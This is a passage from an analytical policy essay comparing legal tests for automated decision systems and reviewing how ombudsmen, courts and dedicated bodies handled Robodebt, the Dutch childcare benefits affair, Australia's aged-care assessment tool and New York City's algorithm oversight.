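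The privacy rules are narrower. From 1 January 2027 they cover technology, whether or not it is AI, that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. A company will have to notify people beforehand, explain decisions on request and, in some cases, let people opt out.

A company avoids the privacy rules' duties if a person involved in the decision knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is more precise than requiring "meaningful" involvement, but a company could formally meet the last requirement by giving a clerk authority that her manager never lets her use.

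In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI law before it took effect. The 2024 law, which legislators had postponed to June 2026, would have covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions about people and required companies to assess its impact. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 and applies to automated technology that materially influences such decisions. It drops the impact assessments and relies more on notice, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review.

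These laws combine the three choices in different ways:

| Test | Covers rules-based systems? | Covers decisions a human signs? | Who classifies the system first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Yes, if they replace or assist judgement | Yes | The department |
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes | Only if the review is token, or someone else's score largely settles the result | The organisation using it |
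| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Doubtful for those that merely apply human-set rules | Only without meaningful involvement | The organisation using it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk | No | Yes | The provider |
| US federal memorandum | No | Yes, if the output is a principal basis | The agency |
| California privacy rules | Yes | Only without genuine involvement | The business |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Probably | Yes, if the output materially influences the decision | The business |

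### Two systems under every test

Two hypothetical systems show how much these choices matter. A public housing agency uses a program that adds up points for overcrowding, medical need and years on the waiting list. Officials chose the points, and no statute fixes them. An official reads each family's file, can change the score and usually confirms it. The other system is a hiring filter that a large employer trained on the records of past staff. It scores each applicant and automatically rejects the lowest-scoring 80%, whose applications nobody reads.

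Suppose in each case that the operator is one the law binds, so that the results depend only on the system:

| Test | Housing score | Hiring filter |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Covered, because it assists an official's judgement | Covered; at Level III or IV it could not reject anyone by itself |
| GDPR Article 22 | Not covered while the official's review is real | Covered; lawful only under one of the three exceptions |
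| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Not covered, because of the review and perhaps also the human-set rules | Covered; allowed with safeguards |
| EU AI Act, high-risk | Not covered, because people wrote all the rules | Covered from December 2027; profiling rules out the exemption |
| US federal memorandum | Not covered, for the same reason | Covered |
| California privacy rules | Not covered while the official's review is real | Covered from January 2027 |
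| California employment rules | Not covered, because it is not about employment | Covered |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Probably covered | Covered |

Every test covers the hiring filter, but only Canada's clearly covers the housing score, which could do more harm. A rejected job applicant can apply elsewhere, unless other employers' systems also reject her, while a family with too few points may spend years in an overcrowded flat. If the agency forgot to count points for a disabled child, the official might confirm the wrong score without noticing.

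Small changes to a system can change which laws cover it. If the housing agency replaced its officials' points with weights learned from past cases, the American federal test would cover the program and the EU's probably would, even if every family kept the same place in the queue. If the agency instead stopped having an official check the scores, Article 22 and California's privacy rules would apply. If legislators wrote the points into a statute that left no room for judgement, Canada's directive might no longer cover the program.

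The employer could also have a recruiter properly consider every application. The GDPR, UK and California privacy tests would then no longer cover the hiring filter, but all the others still could. Exempting the filter from those three seems reasonable if the recruiter catches its mistakes, but much less so if she defers to it.

In practice, the limits on which operators are covered leave larger gaps. Neither Canada's directive nor the American federal memorandum binds private employers, and California's privacy rules apply to businesses, not public agencies. A Californian city could therefore use the housing score without meeting any of the American tests, unless Colorado's law or the federal memorandum applied to it some other way.

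### How operators can avoid the tests

Article 22, the UK articles and California's privacy rules have an obvious weakness. An organisation covered only because nobody signs its decisions can hire someone to sign them, and there is evidence that reviewers often miss errors. European authorities reject token reviews, but inspectors have to be able to recognise them. Logs would help, for example by showing that a recruiter reviewed 500 applications in 40 minutes, or less than five seconds each. It would be harder to prove that a review was token if the recruiter spent three minutes on each application but always followed the score, since the score might usually be right.

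Where a signature isn't enough to avoid coverage, a company can relabel its product as decision support. The hiring filter's vendor could replace automatic rejections with a ranked list, knowing that recruiters will run out of time after the first 50 names, and then say that the software only puts applications in order. Vendors can make this argument when coverage depends on whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision or has "material influence" on it. The argument fails for the hiring filter under the EU's profiling rule, because ranking applicants means evaluating them. Canada's directive is the hardest to avoid in this way, because it covers even a summary that an officer reads.

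A vendor might also train a model on past cases, copy the results into a simple table of points and sell the table as a product that isn't AI. Strictly, the EU's exclusion shouldn't apply, because people didn't write those rules by themselves. But an inspector who saw only the table might not realise that a model had produced it. The vendor would gain nothing from this under a law that covers both AI and rules written by people.

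Self-classification is a problem for all these tests, as it is for New York City's hiring law, because operators or providers usually decide whether the law applies before outsiders see the system. Canada's published questionnaires and the EU's register help, but a system appears in them only if its owner admits that it meets the first part of the test. A provider that decides its recruitment tool is exempt must still register it, but a provider that wrongly believes its tool isn't AI will not appear in the register. An authority would find that tool only through complaints or its own inspections.

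### The case for narrow tests

Defenders of narrow tests can first point to the work that compliance requires. Canada's questionnaire has 106 questions, and officials also have to consult lawyers and keep the answers up to date. That may be reasonable for a department that pays benefits to a million people, but a heavy burden for a small charity that uses a spreadsheet to decide whom to visit first. Canada's government exempts research for a similar reason, to avoid unduly burdening researchers or discouraging them from exploring new technology.

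The burden of covering many systems depends on how much the law requires for each one. Canada varies its requirements by impact level, but every covered department must complete a questionnaire to find out which level applies. A shorter first form would reduce this work without leaving out any systems, but it would also give the department less evidence for choosing the level.

Narrow tests, which exempt decisions with real human involvement, may also encourage companies to keep people in the process. If an employer has the same duties whether or not a recruiter reads each application, it has less reason to pay the recruiter. But companies have an equal reason to pretend that people are involved, so this argument depends on whether regulators can easily detect the pretence.

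Existing law can deal with a rules-based system once a case reaches court, because a judge can compare the rule with the statute. But most claimants never sue, and the parents who challenged Universal Credit's treatment of paydays needed more than two years. An agency that had to assess its rules beforehand might have noticed the problem before paying anyone.

Legal certainty is a stronger argument for some narrow tests. A company that sells software for filtering job applications can tell from the EU's list that the Act probably applies. It would have much more trouble with a law that covered any system with "serious effects on people". Investors and small firms have a fair interest in knowing whether a law applies before they spend money on a product. Lists go out of date, but the European Commission can add uses to the EU's.

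Narrow wording can still be unclear. The GDPR's "solely" is a narrow term, but the regulation had applied for more than five years before the Court of Justice ruled on credit scores like SCHUFA's, and lenders still have to guess what "draws strongly" means. It is similarly unclear which tasks count as "preparatory" under the EU's four exemptions. A law that covered every system used in hiring, whether or not it learned from data or a human signed off on the decision, would reach more systems and be easier to apply.

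Legislators could also list uses that are presumed to be covered, as the American federal memorandum does. A listed use would be covered unless the operator publicly explained why it shouldn't be, and an outside body could reject the explanation. Companies would know whether their uses were presumed to be covered, and those seeking an exemption would have to provide the evidence. The list would still miss harmful uses that nobody had thought to include, which is another reason to give the outside body broad authority.

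## How well have ombudsmen, courts and existing regulators coped?

An ombudsman or administrative court can examine almost any official decision, so it rarely has to establish first whether the software involved uses AI or whether a person signed the decision letter. Australia and the Netherlands both had such bodies when their governments used automated systems to demand money from people who did not owe it. In both countries someone had noticed the problem by 2017, but the demands continued until 2019.

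### How Robodebt created false debts

From 2016 to 2019, the Australian government used software to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The software compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared each fortnight to Centrelink, the benefits agency. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no better evidence, the software spread the income reported by the employer evenly over the period of employment, often a whole year. It then recalculated every payment as if the person had earned that average each fortnight.

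This example uses invented figures and simplified rules. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight. A claimant can earn $100 a fortnight before the benefit is reduced, and every further dollar earned reduces it by 50 cents. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. Then she loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives the full benefit. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 over 26 fortnights.

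| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $450 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

The $26,000 was accurate, but her entitlement depended on what she earned each fortnight, which an annual total can't show. Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay stays the same. Carney (2026) notes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that government departments already held data showing that many claimants' pay varied.

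The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Centrelink should have had evidence of a debt before demanding payment, but it asked people to disprove one, sometimes with payslips several years old. Carney puts the total at 794,000 unfounded debts raised against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 cost $548.5 million.

### Who could have stopped it?

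| Date | Body | What happened | Effect on the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Administrative Appeals Tribunal | A member ruled that an average did not prove a debt | None beyond that person's case |
| April 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Recommended clearer letters and more help for claimants | Better communication, same method |
| February 2019 | Federal Court | A claimant, Madeleine Masterton, began a case | None, because Centrelink dropped her debt before a ruling |
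| November 2019 | Federal Court | The government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato | The government had stopped relying on averaging alone eight days earlier |
| June 2021 | Federal Court | A judge approved the settlement of a class action | Refunds and compensation |

The tribunal quickly found the fault. It offered merits review, in which a tribunal member re-examines the facts and can replace the official's decision. Carney, a law professor who has studied this history, made the March 2017 ruling himself while he sat on the tribunal.

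His ruling settled one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and they did not bind Centrelink in other cases. Centrelink could have appealed its losses to a higher division, which did publish its decisions, but it chose not to and so avoided a public ruling that other claimants could have relied on. At its busiest the scheme sent out about 20,000 letters a week, so losing every case that reached the tribunal would have had little effect on the scheme.

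The Ombudsman was in a much better position to examine the whole scheme, and began investigating it in January 2017. But its report that April dealt mostly with how fairly and clearly Centrelink treated people, and did not settle whether averaging was lawful. The departments accepted the recommendations, but clearer letters did not stop Centrelink from demanding money that people did not owe. Ministers also cited the report in the scheme's defence. The Royal Commission into Robodebt later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman during the investigation, which only partly explains why the report left the legal question open.

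Courts could give a public answer on the law, but only after someone sued. Few people will go to court over a debt of a few thousand dollars, and both Masterton and Amato had free representation from Victoria Legal Aid. In Masterton's case, Centrelink recalculated the debt as zero, which left the judge with little to decide. Amato's case ended on 27 November 2019, nearly 33 months after the tribunal's ruling, when the government consented to an order that the debt decision had no proper basis.

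### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether parents had been entitled to it. If parents hadn't paid all of their own contribution, or couldn't document that they had, officials could demand the whole year's benefit back. A family that had received €10,000 and left €300 of its contribution unpaid could therefore owe the full €10,000.

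From 2013 the administration also used a machine-learning system to choose which applications to check. The system counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. An official examined the files with the highest scores but did not know why a family had scored highly. The rigid rule then made any mistake ruinous. Tens of thousands of families suffered, many with an immigrant background.

In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the administration for its treatment of 232 families whose benefits it had stopped, and called for compensation, which the administration did not pay at the time. Parents who appealed did no better, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the all-or-nothing demands for years. It reversed its position only in October 2019, and later admitted that it had kept to its strict approach for too long.

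The data protection authority found in 2020 that the administration had processed people's nationality unlawfully, and fined it €2.75 million in 2021. By then a parliamentary inquiry had reported that officials, legislators and judges had all failed the parents, and the cabinet had resigned. (The government later gave the same authority a unit for coordinating the supervision of algorithms.)

The two affairs went wrong in different ways. An Australian tribunal member read the law correctly but could not make the department apply his reading to everyone. The Dutch court could have changed the administration's practice with a single judgment but for years chose not to. Carney cites research by Bouwmeester that found several common causes when checks on automated welfare decisions fail: secrecy about the systems, political pressure for tough conditions on benefits, complicated appeal procedures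 and too little legal aid.

### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. Two of its recommendations concern automated decisions in general.

Under Recommendation 17.1, the government should consider legislating a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. People affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to seek review. Departments should say on their websites that they use automation and explain in plain language how it works. They should also make their business rules and algorithms available, so that independent experts can examine them.

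Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The body would examine technical aspects, fairness, bias and how easily people can use the service.

The second recommendation fills the gap that the tribunal's rulings exposed. An auditor who compared the averages with people's payslips in 50 Robodebt cases would have found the fault within weeks, without waiting for any of them to appeal. The Commission left open whether this auditor should be a new institution or part of an existing one. In both recommendations, it asked the government only to "consider" acting, which let the government agree without committing to a date.

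Carney judges that reforms since then have restored adequate ways for individuals to get a decision corrected, but have neglected systemic harm.

### The Ombudsman after Robodebt

The Ombudsman has since dealt more directly with whether automated decisions are lawful. Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report* describes an inquiry into a practice similar to Robodebt's. From about 2003 to December 2020, the benefits agency unlawfully divided people's wages between different fortnights when it calculated their payments. The Ombudsman issued a public statement in August 2023 on whether the practice was lawful, and a second investigation examined how the agencies were handling the affected debts. Finding and explaining the error was useful, but it had lasted about 17 years, during which the tribunals and auditors all missed it or failed to end it.

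In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported on a newer fault. A system that checks whether unemployed people meet their obligations had unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025). Green Left strongly opposes the policy, but the count is the Ombudsman's.

One visa case shows what an ombudsman does well. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) concerns a man identified as Mr D, who had successfully challenged the refusal of a protection visa. One division of the tribunal sent his application back to the Department of Home Affairs, so a second division then said it had no jurisdiction over it. Staff entered "no jurisdiction" in the records without the reason. The software treated this as proof that he had never made a valid application for review, and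 cancelled the bridging visa that allowed him to stay and work.

His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision, but officials still told him to apply again. They rejected his next two applications, the first unlawfully and the second unreasonably. His employer suspended him, and the family had no income for more than two months. He got his visa back on a third application, before the Ombudsman reported. The investigation led to an explanation, an apology, a route to compensation and a promise to review the safeguards. The department accepted all six recommendations.

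The investigator in this case needed access to the records and the patience to reconstruct what had happened. Neither this case nor Robodebt required software expertise. But the report came out in September 2025, nearly two years after the cancellation in October 2023. If the same fault had affected 5,000 people, investigating complaints at that speed would have helped few of them.

### An assessment tool that nobody can override

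In 2026 the same Ombudsman took on a harder case, Support at Home, the Australian program that pays for care in older people's own homes. A trained assessor visits or calls the applicant and enters details of her health, mobility and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool. The tool then places her in one of eight funding levels, and a separate algorithm sets her priority.

In The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing insists that the tool is not AI, because it applies rules from the Aged Care Rules 2025. By that reasoning, the EU's AI Act would not cover the tool, although it decides how much help a frail person gets with washing and meals.

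The assessor cannot change the result. In the lead-up to the May 2024 budget, the government decided to remove the power to override it, according to a Senate hearing reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Yet a May 2025 guide for assessors, quoted by HelloCare (2025), still allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's results. The removal took effect on 1 November 2025.

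There is good reason to doubt that the tool is always right. It combines 11 established assessment instruments, and Aged Care Insite points out that their errors compound. If each instrument were correct 95% of the time and their errors were unrelated, all 11 would be correct for only about 57% of people. This doesn't mean that 43% of funding levels are wrong, since one wrong answer may not change the level. But the quality of the individual instruments can't establish that the combined assessment is accurate, and Aged Care Insite found no studies of how well it predicts the services people go on to need.

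Liao recounts in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the tool repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent the cases of people with motor neurone disease were. The disease can take away someone's ability to walk or swallow within months. These failures were an early warning, and in June 2026 the government gave people with the disease a separate priority route.

### What the reviews could and couldn't correct

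In the whole financial year 2024–25, under the old assessment system, people made 170 requests for review. After the tool became mandatory they made 989 in a shorter period. Publicity probably encouraged some of these, and the new program changed what people were asking about, so the increase doesn't measure how much less accurate decisions became. Liao reports what had happened to the 606 requests that the department had finalised by early June:

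| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |

More than half of the 606 requests ended with a withdrawal or a finding that the person had no right to a review. The department changed the result in 59% of the 224 requests that clearly ended in a decision to change or uphold it.

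Even the 59% should be interpreted with care. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney 2026), a policy paper by the Australian member of parliament Kate Chaney, explains that reviewers could not remake a decision themselves. They could reassess the person and enter the new answers into the same tool. A changed result therefore probably means that the first assessor had recorded something wrongly or that the person's health had worsened. If the answers were right but the rules gave too little weight to, say, a risk of falling at night, the reviewer would get the same unsuitable level and record the decision as confirmed.

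This defeats much of the purpose of merits review. The Robodebt tribunal could at least cancel the debt in front of it. Chaney describes a similar restriction in plans for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. Even the independent tribunal could only send the case back for somebody to run the tool again. A review could also take up to 90 days, which is a long wait for someone who can't safely get out of bed.

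A court might not help either. Robodebt was unlawful, but the Aged Care Rules are themselves law, and a judge could find that the aged-care tool followed them exactly.

### The Ombudsman's report of October 2026

The Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026. At that point the office was examining complaints about the tool, not the algorithm itself, as HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported. The charity MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) welcomed the inquiry but warned that it could miss the central problem if it looked only at the complaints. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight and accessible review. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate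 Inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among the features of the program that too often speed up older people's decline.

The Ombudsman published the report on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), its main finding was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The department's public information also did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers led to a result, and without more transparency the Ombudsman considered the tool a "technological black box". Although the system consisted entirely of written rules set out in legislation, evidently neither an ordinary applicant nor an expert could work out why the applicant had got level three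 and not level five.

The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. The criticism about 17.1 is fair, since a department can publish its own business rules. The one about 17.2 applies better to the government as a whole, because a health department could not set up an auditor for every agency's automated decisions.

According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman did not check whether the tool's funding levels and priorities made clinical sense, or measure its error rate. So nobody outside the department yet knows whether the tool underfunds one person in 100 or one in five. To find out, an auditor could have independent clinicians assess several hundred applicants without seeing the tool's results, then compare their assessments with the tool's. The auditor would also have to measure how often the clinicians disagreed with each other. This would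 be much more work than reading complaint files, and would require clinical and statistical staff.

In reply, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that those trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This helps explain why Liao could report, from a different Senate hearing, that the algorithm had never been trialled before its introduction. The department had tested the questions at length, but this did not test whether the final rules turn the answers into suitable levels of care.

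The department also argued that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it consistently. This argument deserves some weight, because two assessors may judge the same person differently, and a family that argues well might get more from a sympathetic one. Experiments on human reviewers also suggest that people often override software in the wrong cases. But a government can limit overrides without abolishing them, for instance by requiring written reasons and a second clinician's agreement. This would also create a record of every case in which professionals thought the tool had failed, evidence that neither side has now.

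The Ombudsman recommended legislation that would let the officials who make these decisions replace a result with their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases.

The investigation brought some results. On 6 October, shortly before the report came out, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether the information would let outside experts reproduce an assessment. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. An independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities should reach Parliament in the first half of that year. An earlier three-month review, which the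 health minister announced in June, had left out human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*).

The Ombudsman was only partly responsible for this. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties had signed a letter calling for human oversight, and the opposition senator Anne Ruston had introduced a bill to restore the override and give people assessed since November a right to reassessment. The Senate's community affairs committee was also examining the program in a broad inquiry, *Support at Home Program* (Parliament of Australia, 2025), due to report on 24 November 2026.

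### A framework and a bill

Three years after the Royal Commission reported, Australia still had no general law on automated government decisions. In July 2026 the government promised to develop a framework, led by the Attorney-General, to better regulate these decisions within federal agencies. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, the announcement by Wells, Rishworth and colleagues, gives no date for legislation and does not mention an auditor.

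Kate Chaney MP introduced her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* on 7 September. It describes a single standard for the whole federal government that would require agencies to be open about where they use automation, require human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and give people a fast right to review. As a private member's bill, it can become law only if the government supports it or a majority outvotes the government.

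In the policy paper behind the bill, Chaney calls for a body independent of government, "such as the Commonwealth Ombudsman", to ensure that agencies comply with the whole framework, and insists that it have enough money and power to do so. She would therefore expand a general body, which is one of the two options in recommendation 17.2.

Her paper describes two gaps in current policy. The government's mandatory rules on responsible AI require impact assessments and a register, but they don't cover software that isn't AI, so neither Robodebt nor the aged-care tool would come under them. The register also isn't public. The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions does cover rules-based systems, but agencies can ignore it. Her proposal would close both gaps by requiring a public register and a risk assessment for every automated system, and would apply stricter duties only to high-risk uses.

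She also reports that nearly 80% of the 761 people who answered a survey in her electorate supported independent oversight. People who choose to answer a politician's survey about automation are probably more worried about it than average, so this is weak evidence of what Australians in general want.

Tribunal members identified Robodebt's unlawfulness, but the department carried on with the scheme. Chaney's argument that the unlawfulness went unidentified for lack of proper independent oversight is therefore too simple. An overseer with the same powers as the 2017 Ombudsman might have found the fault and still failed to stop the scheme. Her proposal would do more good if the overseer could require an agency to publish its legal advice, or to suspend a system while a court considered it.

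### Companies and data protection regulators

Most ombudsmen and administrative courts can't review private companies' decisions. In Europe, this work falls mainly to ordinary courts and to data protection authorities, which enforce Article 22 of the GDPR.

Uber can cut drivers off from its app if it suspects fraud, which ends their income from it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of several drivers who had lost their accounts this way. Uber said that employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court was not convinced that the review was more than symbolic. It treated the decisions as automated and ordered Uber to explain them. The court had checked whether the human review was meaningful, as Article 22 of the GDPR requires, but it could do so only because a drivers' union and a campaign group had helped a few drivers sue.

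A regulator can act for everyone affected at once. Uber has incurred a GDPR fine of €825 million over automated decisions, 300 times what the Dutch tax administration paid for its use of nationality. The Dutch authority normally leads cross-border cases against Uber because the company's European head office is in Amsterdam. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for breaching Article 22, which gives a regulator leverage over a large business. But a fine does not by itself restore a driver's account or pay her lost earnings, and the company can challenge it in court, where the regulator may have to defend it for years.

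The European Data Protection Board, through which national authorities coordinate, chooses one subject a year for joint enforcement and plans to make recruitment the subject for 2027. Each participating authority sends questionnaires to organisations in its country or opens formal investigations, and the Board then compares the findings. This suits hiring software well, because 20 authorities asking the same questions could discover patterns that a rejected applicant can't see, such as hundreds of employers using the same vendor or their recruiters never opening low-scoring applications.

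The timing is useful too, since the EU's high-risk rules for hiring start only in December 2027. But participating authorities will have to use staff who also handle data breaches, marketing calls and CCTV complaints. Questionnaires depend on employers describing their own practices accurately, and British employers who spoke to the ICO often seemed unaware that their decisions were automated.

### Powers, expertise and ignored findings

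A large part of this record is due to missing powers, a problem that more staff would not have solved. In Robodebt, the tribunal could not extend a ruling to people who had not appealed, and no other institution had a duty to do so. Aged-care assessors and reviewers cannot replace the tool's result, and only Parliament can give them that authority. The Ombudsman can recommend that Parliament do this, but cannot suspend the tool in the meantime.

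Expertise and money mattered less in the older cases. Robodebt's calculation, which divided annual salary by 26, was easy to understand, and the main question was legal. The judges who upheld the Dutch rule that took back a whole year's benefit could see what it did. A technical auditor would have been more useful on the Dutch risk model, because parents could not see from their own files that it used nationality. The aged-care tool is the clearest case for specialist staff, because what matters most to applicants is how often it gets their needs wrong. Chaney says the Ombudsman's resources are limited, and an office that mostly resolves complaints is unlikely to have geriatricians and statisticians to spare.

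Agencies also disregarded what they were told. Centrelink kept averaging after losing at the tribunal, the Dutch administration did not compensate the families its Ombudsman had identified, and Home Affairs had the document that proved Mr D right but didn't check it. Broader figures suggest that this is common, though not inevitable. The Commonwealth and ACT Ombudsman's *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (2022) found that agencies had accepted 73 of 77 recommendations from reports published between July 2019 and June 2021, but had implemented only 32 of those 73 (44%) by October 2022. Some of the rest may have needed more time. The National Disability Insurance Agency did better with 14 recommendations on assistive technology, such as wheelchairs. It accepted 12 and had implemented them all by April 2026, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *NDIA implements Ombudsman's assistive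 technology recommendations* (2026). These recommendations mostly concerned guidance and internal processes, which an agency can change without giving up a policy or much money, whereas ending Robodebt meant giving up both.

Two failures fit none of these explanations. The Dutch Council of State had the power, legal expertise and binding authority to help the parents, but it misjudged what the law required. In 2017 the Australian Ombudsman had broad powers to obtain documents, but officials misled its investigation and it did not pursue the legal question until it got an answer. A dedicated body could make either mistake. If it had a duty to test systems on its own initiative, it would be less likely to miss a fault just because nobody had complained. Recommendation 17.2 would allow a government to give an ombudsman the same duty.

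## What have bodies created to oversee algorithms achieved?

Several governments and one large company have set up dedicated bodies for algorithms or AI. New York City has tried the most designs. Since 2018 it has had a task force, a single official, a yearly public list, a law that assigns checks to private auditors and, at least on paper, a new office.

### A task force that never saw a list

In 2017 James Vacca, a New York City Council member, proposed making city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to allocate services and penalties. After agencies and technology companies objected, the Council created a task force instead. Local Law 49 of 2018 required it to recommend how the city should explain automated decisions, test systems for bias and respond when a system harmed someone.

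To do this well, the members needed to know which systems the city used, but they never found out. Two of them, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told the Council in April 2019 that the city had not identified any system for them despite repeated requests. Officials cited privacy and security. The law gave the task force no right to demand this information, and it let agencies withhold proprietary information and anything that might compromise public safety.

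The members also spent months arguing over what an automated decision system was, partly because some officials feared that a broad definition would take in ordinary spreadsheets. *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a critical "shadow report" that Rashida Richardson edited for the AI Now Institute, describes both problems. (Richardson now advises City Hall on technology, according to McDonough (2026), in *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*)

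The task force took almost a year to hold its first public meeting and 18 months to report, as Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* recounts. The task force didn't examine any systems or change any decisions. Its main result was a new post, the algorithms management and policy officer, which Mayor Bill de Blasio created by executive order at its suggestion. The next mayor could therefore remove the post without asking the Council. Eric Adams's administration did so in 2022 and gave the duties to a new Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI).

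The officer seems to have had little effect on how agencies worked. State auditors examined the city's use of AI from January 2019 to November 2022, which includes the entire time the post existed. They found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023).

### The technology office as overseer

The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) published an AI Action Plan with 37 goals in 2023, and a spokesperson later said it had "addressed" 35 of them. Route Fifty could not establish which ones it had finished. In October 2025, OTI's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) promised new or updated policy documents "imminently". When state auditors followed up on their 2023 recommendations, they found that by April 2026 OTI still had no requirements for approving AI tools, no procedures for monitoring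 accuracy and bias, and no definition of acceptable use. Smart Cities Dive reports that OTI had only partially implemented each of the three recommendations.

The office also had a conflict of interest, because it builds AI products itself. Its MyCity website includes a chatbot for business owners. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup found that the chatbot told users that businesses could do things the law forbids, such as taking a share of their workers' tips. An audit by the New York City Comptroller (2026) also found that it gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers. The Comptroller is a general auditor, elected to examine all kinds of city spending, and has no stake in the chatbot's reputation.

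The city now has at least part of the list that the task force wanted. Local Law 35 of 2022 requires each agency to report its algorithmic tools every year, with their purpose, their data and any vendor involved. The number reported grew from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022 to 86 tools at 19 agencies in 2025, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). Agencies may be using more tools, reporting them more honestly, or both.

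Two gaps limit the list's value. The definition quoted in New York City Council's *Int. No. 199* covers only tools derived from machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or similar methods, so a rules-based program like Robodebt's probably wouldn't appear. Agencies also report on themselves. The state auditors concluded in August 2026 that the city still had no complete inventory and no formal process for public concerns about AI, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The risk assessments were also partly voluntary.

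### The hiring-audit law

The city took a different approach with private employers. Local Law 144 of 2021, which it began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

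The audit consists mostly of calculating what share of each sex and racial group the tool selects, then dividing each share by that of the most selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. This is below the American four-fifths guideline, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer must publish the ratio but may keep using the tool unless someone stops it under another law.

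In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had visibly published an audit.

This doesn't prove that the other 373 broke the law. Some probably used no such software. Others may have used it but decided the law didn't apply, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. An employer can say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and nobody outside the company can check. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance".

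Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair. But publishing a bad result could invite a lawsuit, which gives an employer good reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool. If enough employers do this, the published audits will look reassuring regardless of what the unpublished ones show.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller published an audit of its work in December 2025. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that the department received two complaints about hiring tools in the period the auditors reviewed. Most of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools never reached the department. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas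 the auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The 17 suspected violations haven't been tested in a hearing, but the difference between one and 17 is large enough to suggest that the department wasn't looking hard or didn't know what to look for. The auditors urged it to borrow technical staff from OTI and to search for violations without waiting for a complaint, which matters because few rejected applicants know enough to complain.

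### What private auditors would need

Local Law 144 has produced little. It is close to an experiment in replacing a public body with private auditors, which has some appeal because a city would not have to hire statisticians and specialist firms could examine far more tools than a small office could.

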